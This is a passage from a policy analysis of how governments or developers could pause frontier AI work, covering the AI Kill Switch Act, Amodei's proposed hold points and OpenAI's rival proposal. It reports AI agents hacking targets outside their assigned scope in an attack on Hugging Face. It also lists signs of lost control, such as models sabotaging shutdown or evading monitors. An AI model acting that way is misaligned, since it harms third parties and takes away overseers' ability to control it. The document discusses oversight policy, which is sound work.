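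An agreement among developers would carry the most antitrust risk. A shared auditor might be easier to arrange because METR already works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. However, neither company appears to have given METR the power to call a pause. A legal requirement would avoid the antitrust problem and bind companies that would never volunteer.

Any version would also need a broader trigger, because one based on a capability test would not have required these companies to stop when a model hacked something outside its assigned target.

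### What governments could order

The Interior Department could stop deepwater drilling in 2010 by withholding permits, but a US company generally doesn't need a permit to start a training run. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order allowing the government to assess the national security risks of the most advanced models before their release, according to Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power*. Such an assessment comes too late to stop a dangerous test during development. In September Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it was ahead of China.

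The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would give the Department of Homeland Security more direct power. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* sets out how it would work:

- The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. The company must offer the system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it.
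- The department could act if unintended AI behavior caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. It could also act on signs of lost control, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown or evading its monitors.
- An order would have to be proportionate. Officials might first tell the company to limit access or computing power, and order a full shutdown only if the danger called for it.
- The company would carry out the order itself, because the government would have no switch of its own.

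A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

The bill might not have covered most of the Hugging Face attack. According to Holland & Knight, about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and only 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, the internal model would fall outside the bill. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against this sort of intrusion. The July attack supports his view, since OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until about a week after it began. An order could still have kept similar tests from restarting if the bill had covered them.

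Thierer also fears that companies would meet the government's minimum and stop competing to be safer. That could happen, but companies can already do less than the bill would require.

The bill appears to let officials issue orders to a company after an incident involving its own system. It would therefore allow single-operator halts, but officials who suspected an industry-wide fault might have no grounds to stop a company that had not yet had an incident.

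Amodei's proposals would set hold points for every leading developer without waiting for an incident. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for a federal law that requires risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and that limits how fast AI can improve itself. Public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor.

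Amodei does not want a general moratorium. He calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large and he believes companies can build it safely. thezvi replies that the worry about other states applies only to a pause that excludes them, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

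OpenAI made a competing proposal hours after Amodei's essay appeared. OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human intelligence, but does not name anyone to enforce them. It would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures.

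A law would allow Anthropic to be more cautious without falling behind its competitors. Its voluntary wait is 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants Congress to impose. Amodei says the company may lengthen its own wait over time, but for now the difference suggests how much extra delay Anthropic would accept only if its competitors had to accept it too.
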